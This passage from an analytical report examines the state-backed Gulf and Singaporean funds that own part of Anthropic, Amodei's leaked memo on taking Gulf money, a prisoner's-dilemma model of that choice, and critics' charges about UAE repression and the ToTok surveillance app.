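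Abu Dhabi has most likely owned part of Anthropic since 2024, first through Mubadala and later through MGX, though the date of any transfer between them is unknown. Anthropic first named MGX as a buyer of new shares in Series G, but Gulf state money was already invested in the company more than a year before Amodei's July 2025 memo.

### MGX's stakes in rival laboratories

MGX also owns part of OpenAI and xAI. It co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round in 2026, its fifth follow-on investment in the company, and joined xAI's $20 billion round. According to Fortune (2026), xAI has since become part of SpaceX, and IHC, another company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, had invested in SpaceX in 2022.

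Many of Anthropic's private investors back OpenAI too, but MGX both owns shares in OpenAI and funds Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme in the United States. G42 is building a related cluster, Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. In France, MGX is planning up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity with the state bank Bpifrance and the AI developer Mistral, which will get priority access to it.

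EnterpriseAM reads this as neutrality, with the UAE trying to be a partner to everyone. That seems right about the shareholdings, but Abu Dhabi's largest domestic AI project depends on OpenAI, not Anthropic. If the two companies' interests clashed, MGX would have more reason to protect its relationship with OpenAI.

G42, one of MGX's founders, also develops its own models, which makes it a small competitor of Anthropic. It is probably a customer too. The Intercept examined internet records and found that both G42 and MGX had set up their servers so that staff could use Anthropic's tools.

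### The Qatar Investment Authority

Qatar founded QIA in 2005 to invest its surplus income from oil and gas, mainly liquefied natural gas. The state owns it, and the emir, Qatar's hereditary ruler, appoints its board. Sheikh Bandar bin Mohammed Al Thani, the governor of the central bank and a member of the ruling family, has been chairman since 2023. He replaced the foreign minister, who had just become prime minister.

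QIA discloses less than Temasek. It announces selected deals but does not publish full accounts or a complete list of holdings, so outsiders have to estimate its size. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) gives a figure of $524 billion.

Anthropic named QIA as a significant investor in its Series F. Bloomberg described this as the company opening the door to Middle Eastern sovereign wealth, a source of capital it had "previously ignored". That is accurate for money Anthropic raised itself, but Mubadala already owned shares it had bought second-hand. The size of QIA's Series F investment was undisclosed, according to bne IntelliNews' *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F* (2025).

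Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that QIA has also invested in xAI. Semafor nonetheless ranks the UAE first among Gulf states for private money invested in the leading AI developers, because MGX has stakes in three of them.

### How Singapore compares with the Gulf

Two widely used ratings place Singapore above both Gulf states on political freedom, though neither classifies it as a full democracy. Freedom House, an American organisation that has long received US government money, scores countries from 0 to 100 on political rights and civil liberties. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, sorts countries into four types, from liberal democracy to closed autocracy. The table uses their 2025 editions, and The Intercept gave the same score for the UAE in June 2026.

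| | Singapore | Qatar | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House score | 48 (partly free) | 25 (not free) | 18 (not free) |
| V-Dem type | Electoral autocracy | Closed autocracy | Closed autocracy |

V-Dem calls a country an electoral autocracy if it holds multiparty elections that are not free and fair enough to count as democratic. Singapore's People's Action Party has governed since 1959. It won 87 of the 97 elected seats in 2025 with about 66 per cent of the vote, helped by how constituencies are drawn and by strict laws on speech and protest. Still, opposition parties hold seats and question ministers. The UAE bans political parties. Qatar elected part of its advisory council once, in 2021, and abolished those elections after a referendum in 2024.

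The funds rank differently by how close they are to the security services. MGX is the closest, because its chairman is the serving national security adviser. Temasek is probably next, because its chairman coordinated Singapore's national security policy until 2025 and it owns about half of ST Engineering, the country's main defence company. GIC's board includes the prime minister and other serving ministers, but its chairman's career was in general government. QIA's chairman is a central banker. On this point Qatar looks more like Singapore than like Abu Dhabi, although the chairman's job title may not mean much in a state where the emir appoints all senior officials.

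All three countries want an AI industry of their own. The UAE's plans are by far the largest and centre on Stargate UAE. Qatar started later. In December 2025 QIA launched an AI company called Qai, which announced a $20 billion infrastructure venture with the Canadian firm Brookfield. Like MGX, QIA therefore has an AI business at home that could benefit from a good relationship with Anthropic.

Singapore has less land and energy for data centres than the Gulf states, and its strategy puts more weight on research, training and getting businesses to use AI. It funds SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asian languages. These models are too small to compete with Claude, so Singapore has less to gain from Anthropic's technical secrets than a country that hopes to build frontier models. Like the Gulf states, though, it would benefit from early access to new models or a large Anthropic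 office.

None of the three is a treaty ally of the United States, but all have close military ties with it. Qatar hosts the largest American base in the Middle East, and American forces also use bases in the UAE and Singapore. Donald Trump visited Qatar and the UAE in May 2025 on the first major foreign trip of his second term. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) describes his approach there as more transactional than that of Joe Biden, who had tried to control exports of American chips in detail.

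Abu Dhabi's ties with Washington are also personal. Four days before Trump's inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon signed a deal to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, according to a report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority staff. No similar deal is known for Singapore.

China matters to all three economies. It is Singapore's largest trading partner, and about 18 per cent of Temasek's portfolio was exposed to it in March 2025. SEA-LION's developers built a recent version on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qatar sells gas to China under contracts of up to 27 years. The UAE's links to China have worried American officials more, because they involved the companies now closest to American AI. Under American pressure, G42 removed equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and sold its shares in Chinese technology firms.

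The Biden administration's chip rules give some indication of how Washington saw these differences. In January 2025, the administration listed 18 close partners that could buy advanced AI chips with few limits. Singapore was instead placed in the middle group with Qatar and the UAE, partly because officials feared that smugglers were sending chips through it to China. Trump cancelled the rules before they took full effect.

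### Whether Singapore's money is a different case

The best argument for treating Singapore separately is that its government uses power and money differently from the Gulf rulers. Someone who objects to Gulf investment because it enriches rulers who jail critics and answer to nobody has less reason to object to Singapore's. Its government restricts speech and has many advantages over the opposition, but voters could remove it. Returns on the reserves go into a public budget under a known rule, and parliament can ask about a bad investment, as it did after FTX. Nobody has made allegations against GIC or Temasek like those linking G42 to the hacking of dissidents.

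Singapore also has a lot to lose from misusing a stake. GIC has investments in more than 40 countries, and governments let it buy into banks and infrastructure because they expect it to behave like an ordinary investor. If it pressed Anthropic for political favours and this became public, its other investments could suffer. This reason is less specific to Singapore, though, because QIA and Mubadala also own large stakes in Western companies and would also be hurt by a loss of trust.

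The opposing argument is that Singapore differs from Abu Dhabi and Qatar only in degree. Serving politicians, including the prime minister, sit on GIC's board, and a former national security minister chairs Temasek. The president's approval of appointments is a check on paper, but the current president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, was a minister in the governing party and deputy chairman of GIC before his election in 2023. Temasek's chief executive from 2004 to 2021 was Ho Ching, the wife of Lee Hsien Loong, who was prime minister for nearly all of that time. If the Singaporean government wanted something from Anthropic, it could easily get GIC or Temasek to ask for it.

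Singapore's investors also do business with Abu Dhabi's. Temasek joined an AI infrastructure partnership that MGX founded with BlackRock and Microsoft, and in October 2025 the partnership agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for $40 billion. If an investor gains influence because a company hopes for more of its money, GIC should have plenty of influence, since it had invested in Anthropic before, led the February round, and probably put more into it than MGX did.

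Singapore's better record matters a great deal to the worry about helping repressive governments, but less to the worry that a company will defer to any large government-backed shareholder, because democratic governments can want favours too.

A company that wanted a clear rule would also have to decide which countries or funds to exclude. Refusing money from every country that V-Dem calls an autocracy would exclude all four investors. Refusing money from countries that Freedom House rates "not free" would exclude MGX and QIA but allow the two from Singapore. A ban on funds chaired by serving security officials would exclude only MGX.

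## Anthropic's case for taking Gulf money

In March 2024 Anthropic ruled out Saudi Arabia as a shareholder but did not object to Abu Dhabi, and it did not publicly explain either decision. Most of what outsiders know about its reasoning on Gulf money comes from unnamed sources and one leaked message to staff. In his long public essays, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses AI and authoritarian governments in terms of chips, data centres and military power, and hardly touches on who may own shares in an AI company.

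### The Saudi refusal and the FTX shares

The question of whether to take Gulf money arose when FTX's administrators sold the Anthropic shares that the exchange had bought for $500 million in 2021. Reuters' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds* puts the holding at 7.84 per cent of the company, citing court documents.

According to CNBC's *Anthropic privately rules out Saudi Arabia as potential investor* (2024), Anthropic's founders told the bankers that they would not accept Saudi money, and one source said that executives had cited national security. Amodei and his sister Daniela, a co-founder, had the right to challenge any buyer, but they took no part in the talks and did not plan to challenge Mubadala. Anthropic declined to comment.

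Nobody has said publicly what the security concern was. CNBC suggested that it might be about technology with both civilian and military uses, which the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) watches closely when it reviews foreign stakes in American companies. CNBC also noted that Saudi Arabia was growing closer to China, but American officials had similar worries about the UAE because of G42's links to China. The Saudi government's human rights record, especially the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, may have mattered more than the sources acknowledged, though this is a guess.

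The refusal cost Anthropic no money, because the proceeds went to FTX's creditors and only they could lose from turning away a rich bidder. The shares also carried no voting rights. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do when its own funding was at stake.

The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment, the Mubadala subsidiary that paid about $500 million. At the $18.4 billion valuation used for the sale, that bought

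0.5 ÷ 18.4 ≈ 2.7 per cent

of Anthropic, about as much as $10 billion would have bought in February 2026.

ATIC bought about 38 per cent of FTX's stake in Anthropic. Some accounts say it bought most of the stake, but that is true only of the first batch of shares. Bitcoinist reports that FTX later sold its remaining 15 million shares for more than $452 million to other buyers, led by the venture capital fund G Squared. Another Emirati buyer, the private property group DAMAC, paid $50 million for about 1.67 million shares, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. DAMAC's chairman, Hussain Sajwani, says he had only a couple of hours to bid.

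By the spring of 2024, Anthropic's founders had let an Emirati state fund become a part-owner, although they could have objected. In 2025, the company began seeking Gulf money itself.

### "Machines of Loving Grace"

In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about how AI could help medicine, science and poor countries. In a passage on war and government that The Intercept quotes, he called AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate" and concluded that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. He used "powerful AI" to mean systems more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running in millions of copies.

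Amodei wanted democracies to set the terms to keep authoritarian states from overpowering them and to prevent human rights abuses inside those states. He returned to the second danger in a later essay, arguing that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. A government could avoid such refusals if it could hand surveillance and policing to AI.

He proposed a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply of advanced chips, keep them from adversaries, and offer the benefits of AI to countries that joined. This strategy concerns who builds and controls the technology. The essay left open whether an authoritarian government may profit from it as a shareholder.

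Accepting a shareholder who has no control is compatible with the aim of keeping democracies ahead. It fits less well with the aim of preventing abuses inside authoritarian countries, because money also helps a ruler stay in power.

### The July 2025 memo

In July 2025, Amodei told staff in a Slack message that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, and he laid out the reasons for and against it. WIRED obtained the message and published parts of it that month.

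Amodei's main reason for taking Gulf money was the amount available. He estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" in capital and thought that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier", meaning among the companies with the most capable models. Anthropic was much smaller then, and that sum exceeded its entire valuation, which was $61.5 billion when it raised $3.5 billion in March (CNBC, 2025). Within days of the leak, news reports described talks with Middle Eastern investors and a new valuation of $150 billion to $170 billion.

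Anthropic argues that staying on the frontier serves safety as well as profit, because rivals and governments pay attention to a safety-minded developer only if its models are among the best. In a 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, Amodei gave the example of Anthropic's "responsible scaling policy", which ties stricter security to more capable models. Anthropic was the first developer to publish such a policy, and he said the other companies did the same within months.

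If that theory is right, without enough capital Anthropic would eventually lose its influence over how others build AI. But Amodei claimed only that staying on the frontier would be harder without Gulf money, not impossible. How much harder depended on how much others would invest, which nobody could know in July 2025.

He acknowledged the main drawback, which was that the money would probably enrich "dictators". He was not happy about that, but he thought that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

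Amodei's general point is hard to dispute. Any company that sells a useful product will help some people it dislikes, and once its shares trade on an exchange, almost anyone can buy them. But a private company chooses who joins its funding rounds. Amodei was answering someone who wants no bad person ever to benefit, while a more moderate critic would ask only that Anthropic not invite such people to invest. The founders had made such a choice about Saudi Arabia the year before.

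### Shares and the supply chain

Anthropic had campaigned against large AI data centres in the Gulf, so Amodei had to explain why Gulf shareholders were different. He argued that the danger lay in the AI supply chain, meaning advanced chips and the data centres where companies train and run their models. An authoritarian government that obtained these could use them to gain military dominance or pressure democracies. In his view, a "purely financial" investment would not give it chips or data centres.

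The distinction between training models in Abu Dhabi and selling it shares looks strongest in a serious dispute. If the United States and Abu Dhabi fell out while Anthropic was training its models there, Abu Dhabi's government could cut the power, seize the building or try to copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. American courts could do little about it. If Abu Dhabi only owned shares, it would hold a claim on an American company under American law. Washington could freeze those shares, so the asset at risk would be Abu Dhabi's.

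One objection is that MGX could sell its Anthropic shares and spend the profit, about $20 billion, on chips and data centres in Abu Dhabi. This matters less than it seems to, because Abu Dhabi was never short of money. It needed American permission to import the best chips, which a profit on Anthropic shares does not provide.

More seriously, some of the same people are involved in both kinds of deal. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX, which buys the shares, and G42, which builds the data centres. If Abu Dhabi wanted Anthropic to train models there, the request could come from people who already owned part of the company and might be about to buy more. Shares and data centres carry different risks, as Amodei argued, but accepting the investment may make it harder for Anthropic to refuse the data centres.

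### Soft power

Amodei wrote that the prospect of investment in later rounds would give Gulf funds some "soft power" over Anthropic and make it a little harder to turn down their other requests. He also worried that the very largest sums might not be available without concessions. He proposed to find out how much Anthropic could raise without any, which he expected to be many billions, and to "hold firm" if investors asked for concessions.

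A company's ability to refuse an investor's demands depends a good deal on its other sources of funding. Suppose that Gulf funds offer $5 billion towards Anthropic's next round and ask for a data centre in return. Refusing puts only $1 billion at risk if other investors would supply the other $4 billion at the same price, but the whole $5 billion if nobody else would invest.

This creates some tension with Amodei's first argument. The more Anthropic needed Gulf capital to stay on the frontier, the harder it would be to hold firm. If it could easily refuse, it probably had other sources of money, and the case for approaching the Gulf was weaker. The plan in the memo makes most sense if the money is very useful but Anthropic could manage without it.

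Amodei's plan to hold firm was also only a statement of intent. In the parts of the memo that WIRED published, he set no limit on how much of Anthropic Gulf states could own and no procedure for handling a request. Employees had to trust that the company's leaders would refuse later, when they might need the money more.

Amodei correctly expected that the investors would want to invest again. MGX bought more shares twice after Series G, and its spokesperson said that investing over several rounds had helped keep its average entry valuation attractive, Varghese reports. That is an ordinary commercial reason, and an investor can return without having asked for anything.

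### The race to the bottom as a game

Amodei also argued that Anthropic could not sensibly hold back alone. It had pushed unsuccessfully for limits on AI data centres in the Gulf because, without a government to stop them, each company would gain by getting closer to Gulf states than its rivals did. By the time he wrote, he thought most competitors were willing to do even their largest training runs in the UAE or Saudi Arabia. This left Anthropic at a disadvantage, which he wanted to partly offset in a less objectionable way.

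A simple game with two AI companies, A and B, shows how the argument works. Each can take Gulf money or refuse it. The numbers are invented:

- If only one company takes the money, it gains 3 points from being better funded and its rival loses 3. If both take it, neither gets ahead.
- Each company that takes the money also does 1 point of harm by strengthening authoritarian rulers. Both companies care about this, so each subtracts the harm from its own score, whoever caused it.

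| | B refuses | B takes the money |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −4, B: 2 |
| A takes the money | A: 2, B: −4 | A: −2, B: −2 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma. If B refuses the money, A scores 2 by taking it and 0 by refusing. If B takes it, A scores −2 by taking it too and −4 by refusing. A does better by taking the money in either case, and so does B. Both therefore take it and score −2, although each would have scored 0 if both had refused.

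A ban would move both companies from −2 to 0, so A has good reason to support one. Without a ban, A gets −2 if it takes the money and −4 if it doesn't, so it has good reason to take it. A can therefore consistently support a ban for everyone and still take the money if others do, because both choices follow from the same preferences.

The result depends on the numbers. Call the competitive loss from refusing alone *c* and the harm that one company does by taking the money *h*. When the rival has already taken it, A scores −*c* − *h* by refusing and −2*h* by joining in. Joining in is better only if

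*c* > *h*.

Amodei's argument depends on the premise that the company loses more than it achieves by abstaining alone. The table below uses some other values, always assuming that the rival goes ahead.

| Situation | *c* | *h* | Refuse alone | Join in | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling shares, as in the example | 3 | 1 | −4 | −2 | Join in |
| Selling shares when other investors would replace most of the money | 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 | −2 | Refuse |
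| Training models in the Gulf | 3 | 5 | −8 | −10 | Refuse |
| Training models in the Gulf when rivals gain much more from it | 6 | 5 | −11 | −10 | Join in |

The first and third rows together describe Anthropic's position in 2025. Anthropic distinguished shares from the supply chain because, if it believed that hosting did far more harm than shareholding, it could sell shares to Gulf states as its rivals did and still refuse to train models there, even though its rivals would.

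The last row is more awkward for Anthropic because the race-to-the-bottom argument contains no stopping point. If competitors gained enough from training in the Gulf, the same reasoning would justify joining them there. A company that wants a firm limit has to defend it on other grounds, for example that some harms are unacceptable whatever the benefit.

### Whether abstaining alone achieves little

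Some evidence supports Amodei's premise. Abu Dhabi would have had a stake in frontier AI whatever Anthropic did, through MGX's shares in OpenAI and the Stargate UAE project. Refusing the money would have denied Abu Dhabi's rulers some profit, but they had hundreds of billions of dollars to invest elsewhere.

The game leaves out the chance that a refusal changes what the rival does. If A refuses and B then follows its example, both score 0. With the numbers in the first table, A should refuse if it thinks the chance of this is better than one in two. In general the chance has to be greater than

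(*c* − *h*) ÷ (*c* + *h*).

Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies quickly followed Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, so one company's voluntary step can spread. But he also said that Anthropic had held back an early release shortly before ChatGPT came out, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway. Amodei thought the delay had set Anthropic's culture but had come with "real commercial consequences".

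Gulf money looks more like the ChatGPT case. A rival can publish a safety policy at little expense and get credit for it, but refusing billions of dollars is expensive, and more so as competitors accept them. It seems unlikely that OpenAI would have given up MGX's money because Anthropic did, so Amodei was probably right that abstaining alone would not have changed his rivals' behaviour.

The other half of the premise, that abstaining would cost Anthropic a great deal, was less certain because it depended on how much other investors would put in. If they would have replaced most of the money, the conclusion changes, as the second row of the table shows.

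### The charge of hypocrisy

Amodei expected people to call the decision hypocritical. He called this a "Comms Headache" and blamed a media and online audience that he described as "very stupid". He argued that a company can, without being hypocritical, call for a rule that nobody may do something, fail to get it, and then reluctantly do the thing once everyone else has.

The logic is sound, and people use it in ordinary life. Someone might want the council to ban cars from the town centre but keep driving there until it does, because one car fewer makes no difference to the traffic. They would be a hypocrite if they secretly lobbied against the ban, or if they had told other drivers that it was wrong to drive there whatever anyone else did.

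The argument does not quite fit Anthropic's case, though. The company had campaigned for limits on chips and data centres, but it was not known for asking the government to stop AI companies from selling shares to Gulf funds. Amodei was therefore proposing a step that Anthropic had not tried to ban, and that he considered milder, to make up for the harm done by the lack of limits. He needed to answer the complaint that Anthropic spoke of keeping AI out of authoritarian hands while making authoritarian governments part-owners of an AI company. His answer to that is the distinction between shares and the supply chain, and the argument about consistency adds little to it.

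Anthropic does not always follow its rivals when restraint costs a lot of money. *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay, describes the software filters that Anthropic uses to stop Claude from helping anyone make biological weapons. For some models, these filters account for almost 5 per cent of the cost of answering users. Amodei worried about a prisoner's dilemma in which companies remove their filters to save money, and said that no single company could solve it voluntarily, but Anthropic kept its own filters.

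The two decisions are compatible if the filters prevent enough harm to justify the competitive disadvantage they bring, and refusing Gulf money would not. But a race to the bottom is not enough to justify taking the money. Anthropic faced a similar race over the filters and accepted the disadvantage, so its choice about the Gulf rested on a judgement that the harm there was smaller, the disadvantage of refusing was larger, or both.

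### What Anthropic has said since

Amodei has not published the memo's argument under his own name, but he has written about Gulf data centres. In January 2026, a month before Series G, he listed the actors most likely to misuse powerful AI to seize or keep power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then "non-democratic countries with large datacenters", and then AI companies.

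He thought the countries with data centres posed a lesser risk than China because they do not build frontier models, though their governments could still expropriate a data centre and use the AI running in it. In a footnote he wrote that such data centres might help democracies compete with China if companies from those democracies controlled them, and that he did not think they were very risky unless they were very large. On balance he advised caution in countries with weak legal protections.

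This position is milder than the one in the memo, where he had defended Anthropic's opposition to large training clusters in the Middle East. It also makes Gulf shareholders look less worrying, since owning shares is presumably safer than hosting a data centre. But it weakens the limit that was supposed to make the investment acceptable, because if a moderately sized data centre in the Gulf carries little risk, Anthropic has less reason to refuse an investor who asks for one.

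In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments. The paper used China as its main example and did not mention Abu Dhabi's stake. When The Intercept asked about that stake for an article published in June, the company declined to comment.

Also in June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* returned to the idea of a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny both to adversaries. The coalition would gradually admit countries that were "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards, which would include rejecting AI-powered repression.

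This could provide a better argument for dealing with Gulf states than any in the memo. If access to American AI depended on how a government treated its people, doing business with Abu Dhabi might give its government a reason to change. But Amodei was writing about agreements between governments, and he did not mention investors when discussing the coalition. Anthropic has not said publicly that it asked MGX or QIA to accept any such standards before selling them shares.

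Anthropic has never publicly explained its refusal of Saudi money or said whether it still applies. In the memo, Amodei named the UAE and Qatar as possible sources of investment, and Anthropic named no Saudi state fund among its Series F or Series G investors. This would be consistent with a continuing refusal, but the Saudi funds may have chosen not to invest, and Anthropic's lists leave out small and indirect investors.

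## The critics' case against the Gulf money

Most of the public criticism of Anthropic's Gulf investors comes from journalists and is mainly about Abu Dhabi, not Qatar. It began when Amodei's memo leaked in July 2025. Victor Tangermann, writing in the online technology magazine Futurism, accused the company of dropping its ethics for money. He noted that Anthropic had based the "constitution" that guides Claude partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) was milder, calling the choice troubling but "potentially unavoidable".

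The Intercept published the most detailed criticism in June 2026, after MGX had bought shares in both Series G and Series H. Anthropic and G42 declined to comment, and MGX did not respond.

AI safety researchers have also criticised Anthropic, but more for its commercial turn and revised safety commitments than for its shareholders. No Anthropic employee is known to have objected in public. Whoever leaked the memo to WIRED may have done so in protest, though people leak documents for many reasons. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding complains in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, that many people qualified to challenge Anthropic's views on China now work there or hope to. Many of those qualified to criticise its choice of investors may be in the same position.

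People who publicly defend taking the Gulf money are just as hard to find. The best replies to the critics come from Amodei's memo, Anthropic's writing about China, and facts that the critics concede.

The critics' case combines four arguments:

- Anthropic condemns authoritarian AI in China but sells shares to a government that restricts much the same freedoms.
- The profits strengthen that government.
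- The investor's chairman also runs the country's security services.
- A company that gives up one limit because of competition will give up others.

### The charge of a double standard

Anthropic published its policy paper on AI and authoritarian governments on 14 May 2026, two weeks before it announced a funding round that included MGX. The Intercept mainly objects that the paper attacks censorship and repression in China without mentioning that an authoritarian government owns part of Anthropic.

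The evidence that the UAE is repressive is strong. The Intercept reports that the country has no free press or open elections, and that speech that damages "national unity" can be punished with life imprisonment or death. It quotes the U.S. State Department's *2024 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices*, which describes credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention and the repression of people living abroad. The department, which has little reason to exaggerate the faults of a close U.S. partner, also found that the UAE government had taken no credible steps to punish the officials responsible.

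Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* (2026) says that in March 2025 an Emirati court upheld the convictions of 53 activists and dissidents, 43 of whom had life sentences. The charges came from peaceful activism, particularly the founding of an independent advocacy group in 2010. Most of the defendants had been in prison since an earlier mass trial on similar charges. Amnesty International's *United Arab Emirates* describes enforced disappearances of political opponents.

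The Intercept also cites the UAE's low Freedom House score, and calls the organisation "State Department-backed" to show that Washington does not dispute the UAE's record. That description is out of date for the current ratings, because Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) states that only nongovernmental sources fund them. The State Department's report is better evidence of Washington's view. Freedom House separately rates the UAE's internet freedom at 28 out of 100, with no points on whether state surveillance respects privacy.

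There is less evidence about AI in particular. Human Rights Watch describes invasive surveillance at home and abroad but does not mention AI. The Intercept supports the claim that the UAE uses AI to repress people mainly with an expert's judgement and reporting about one messaging app.

Anthropic's best reply is that China is far more dangerous. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives this as the reason for focusing on the Chinese Communist Party. China has a huge military and is the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories close to the frontier. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's January essay, in which he called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. The UAE, by contrast, has about 9.4 million people and no comparable laboratory, and it needs American chips.

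Ding disputes part of this. His research suggests that technologies such as electricity took decades to change armies, so he doubts that a Chinese model could shift the military balance within weeks. One of his readers objected that he barely considers how quickly AI might improve if it speeds up its own development. If Ding is right, Anthropic has less reason for urgency, but China remains a much greater military threat than the UAE.

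The reply is much weaker when applied to repression at home, which requires neither a large army nor a frontier AI laboratory. AI that replaced human enforcers would be as useful to Abu Dhabi's rulers as to China's, and Abu Dhabi could buy the models it needed.

Anthropic wants Washington to deny China advanced chips and access to American models, and defenders can also point out that selling shares to MGX supplies neither. A closer comparison would be selling shares to a Chinese state fund, which Anthropic almost certainly would not do and the American government would probably stop if Anthropic tried.

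Neither government is democratic, so the difference between the two funds would then lie in their governments' relations with Washington. The United States treats the UAE as a partner. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)*, the country joined an American-led initiative on AI supply chains in January 2026, and in July the Commerce Department made it easier for Emirati companies to buy American chips.

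A company can reasonably treat America's partners and rivals differently, but Anthropic describes the contest as one between democracies and authoritarian regimes. Its paper says that its concern is with "any powerful authoritarian political systems" that have frontier AI. Ding criticises this view of the contest for allowing only two outcomes, and a friendly autocracy that finances American AI does not fit into it. Anthropic could defend treating China and the UAE differently, but it has not done so publicly, so the charge of a double standard stands on this point.

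### Tokson's judgement of Anthropic's motives

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah who studies AI and security, told The Intercept that the UAE, like China, is "at the forefront of AI-based authoritarian surveillance". In his view, Abu Dhabi's stake suggests that Anthropic's arguments against authoritarianism reflect "a cynical policy position" more than sincere belief.

Tokson generally agrees with Anthropic about limiting chip exports to China, but he thinks AI companies talk about national security because it helps them avoid regulation. If the public believes that a company's profits and the country's safety go together, Washington is less likely to regulate the company.

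This is an expert's opinion about motives, and he offers no inside information about Anthropic's decisions. Both a cynical company and a sincere one that accepted the reasoning in Amodei's memo would sell shares to MGX. Amodei has also done things that are hard to explain as a plan to avoid regulation. In the January essay that Axios covered, he named AI companies themselves as a serious risk, which tends to invite oversight.

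Anthropic risked government business in its dispute with the Pentagon, which also counts against Tokson's view. The Intercept says the dispute gave the company "a killer marketing advantage", and it probably did help Anthropic's image. But if we treat profitable decisions as proof of greed and costly ones as clever marketing, nothing Anthropic did could count as evidence of sincerity.

The investment does support the weaker claim that Anthropic cares about authoritarianism, but not enough to turn down useful capital from an authoritarian government when it thinks the harm is modest. Amodei told his staff nearly the same thing.

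### Whether the profits strengthen Abu Dhabi

A government that makes money on Anthropic can spend it on anything, including police, prisons and wars abroad. Human Rights Watch cites growing evidence that the UAE has supported the Rapid Support Forces, an armed group in Sudan responsible for widespread war crimes. No one has traced money from Anthropic shares to any of these uses. But money is interchangeable, so the critics need only show that the profits make the government noticeably stronger.

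That is difficult, because Abu Dhabi is already so rich. Of MGX's paper gain of about $20 billion, only about $4.3 billion probably came from shares bought after the FTX sale, mostly or entirely from Anthropic itself. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* puts the assets of just one Abu Dhabi fund, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, at more than $1 trillion. The gain on the later purchases is therefore at most

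4.3 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.4 per cent

of that fund. It would not change what the government can afford.

Another defence is that refusing MGX would only have sent its money to Anthropic's rivals. Semafor lists MGX as an investor in OpenAI and xAI, so Anthropic indeed could not have kept Abu Dhabi out of the industry.

The defence is less convincing as a claim about helping competitors. MGX backed all three companies and did not have to choose between them. If it put $500 million into Series G, in line with what Bloomberg reported, moving all of that to OpenAI's $122 billion round would have supplied 0.4 per cent of the round and hardly changed the competition. That sum was also only 1.7 per cent of Series G, so on these figures Anthropic could probably have managed without it too. If MGX invested several billion, the money would have mattered more to both companies.

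The critics have a better argument about reputation. Human Rights Watch describes a long-term Emirati strategy to improve the country's image, partly by hosting popular international events. Its report does not discuss investments, but a stake in a company known for caution about AI could serve the same purpose. Anthropic named MGX as one of five co-leads in Series G, and the UAE embassy's website publicised the deal. This benefit to Abu Dhabi does not depend on the size of the stake or the profit, so the fact that both were small does not rebut the argument.

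Some critics would object even if the investment had no effect on Abu Dhabi. They think it is wrong to go into business with people who imprison their critics, just as someone might refuse a gift from a criminal who could easily afford it. Calculations about wealth and rivals cannot settle that disagreement.

### An investor chaired by a security chief

Sheikh Tahnoon, MGX's chairman, became national security adviser in 2016. He also chairs the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy, according to Outlook India. The Intercept argues that his positions connect MGX to much of the emirate's surveillance, citing ToTok as its main example.

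ToTok was a free messaging and calling app that appeared in 2019. The UAE blocks calls on WhatsApp and FaceTime, so ToTok appealed to foreign workers who wanted to call home. Millions of people downloaded it. That December, the New York Times reported that the Emirati government was using ToTok to track users' conversations, locations and images.

The Los Angeles Times' *Popular United Arab Emirates chat app ToTok is a government spy tool* (2019) says the report relied on American officials who knew of a classified intelligence assessment and on the newspaper's own investigation. Outsiders cannot check the assessment. Patrick Wardle, a former National Security Agency (NSA) hacker who analysed the app for the newspaper, found no malware in it. ToTok's makers quoted this in their defence, but Wardle thought the app's ordinary appearance was its "genius" as a spying tool. Users willingly gave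 it access to their microphones, contacts and locations. Examining the app on a phone cannot show who reads the data once it reaches the company's servers.

The evidence about who owned the app is firmer. The Associated Press' *Co-creator defends suspected UAE spying app called ToTok* found in company filings that G42 was ToTok's only registered shareholder. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, linked the directors of three companies to Sheikh Tahnoon.

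| Company | Link to ToTok | Sole director | Director's link to Sheikh Tahnoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Registered shareholder | Hamad Khalfan al-Shamsi | Public relations manager of his office |
| Breej Holding | Developer listed in Apple's app store | Hassan al-Rumaithi | Adopted son |
| ToTok Technology | Named in the app's security certificates | Osama al-Ahdali | Executive at his company Royal Group |

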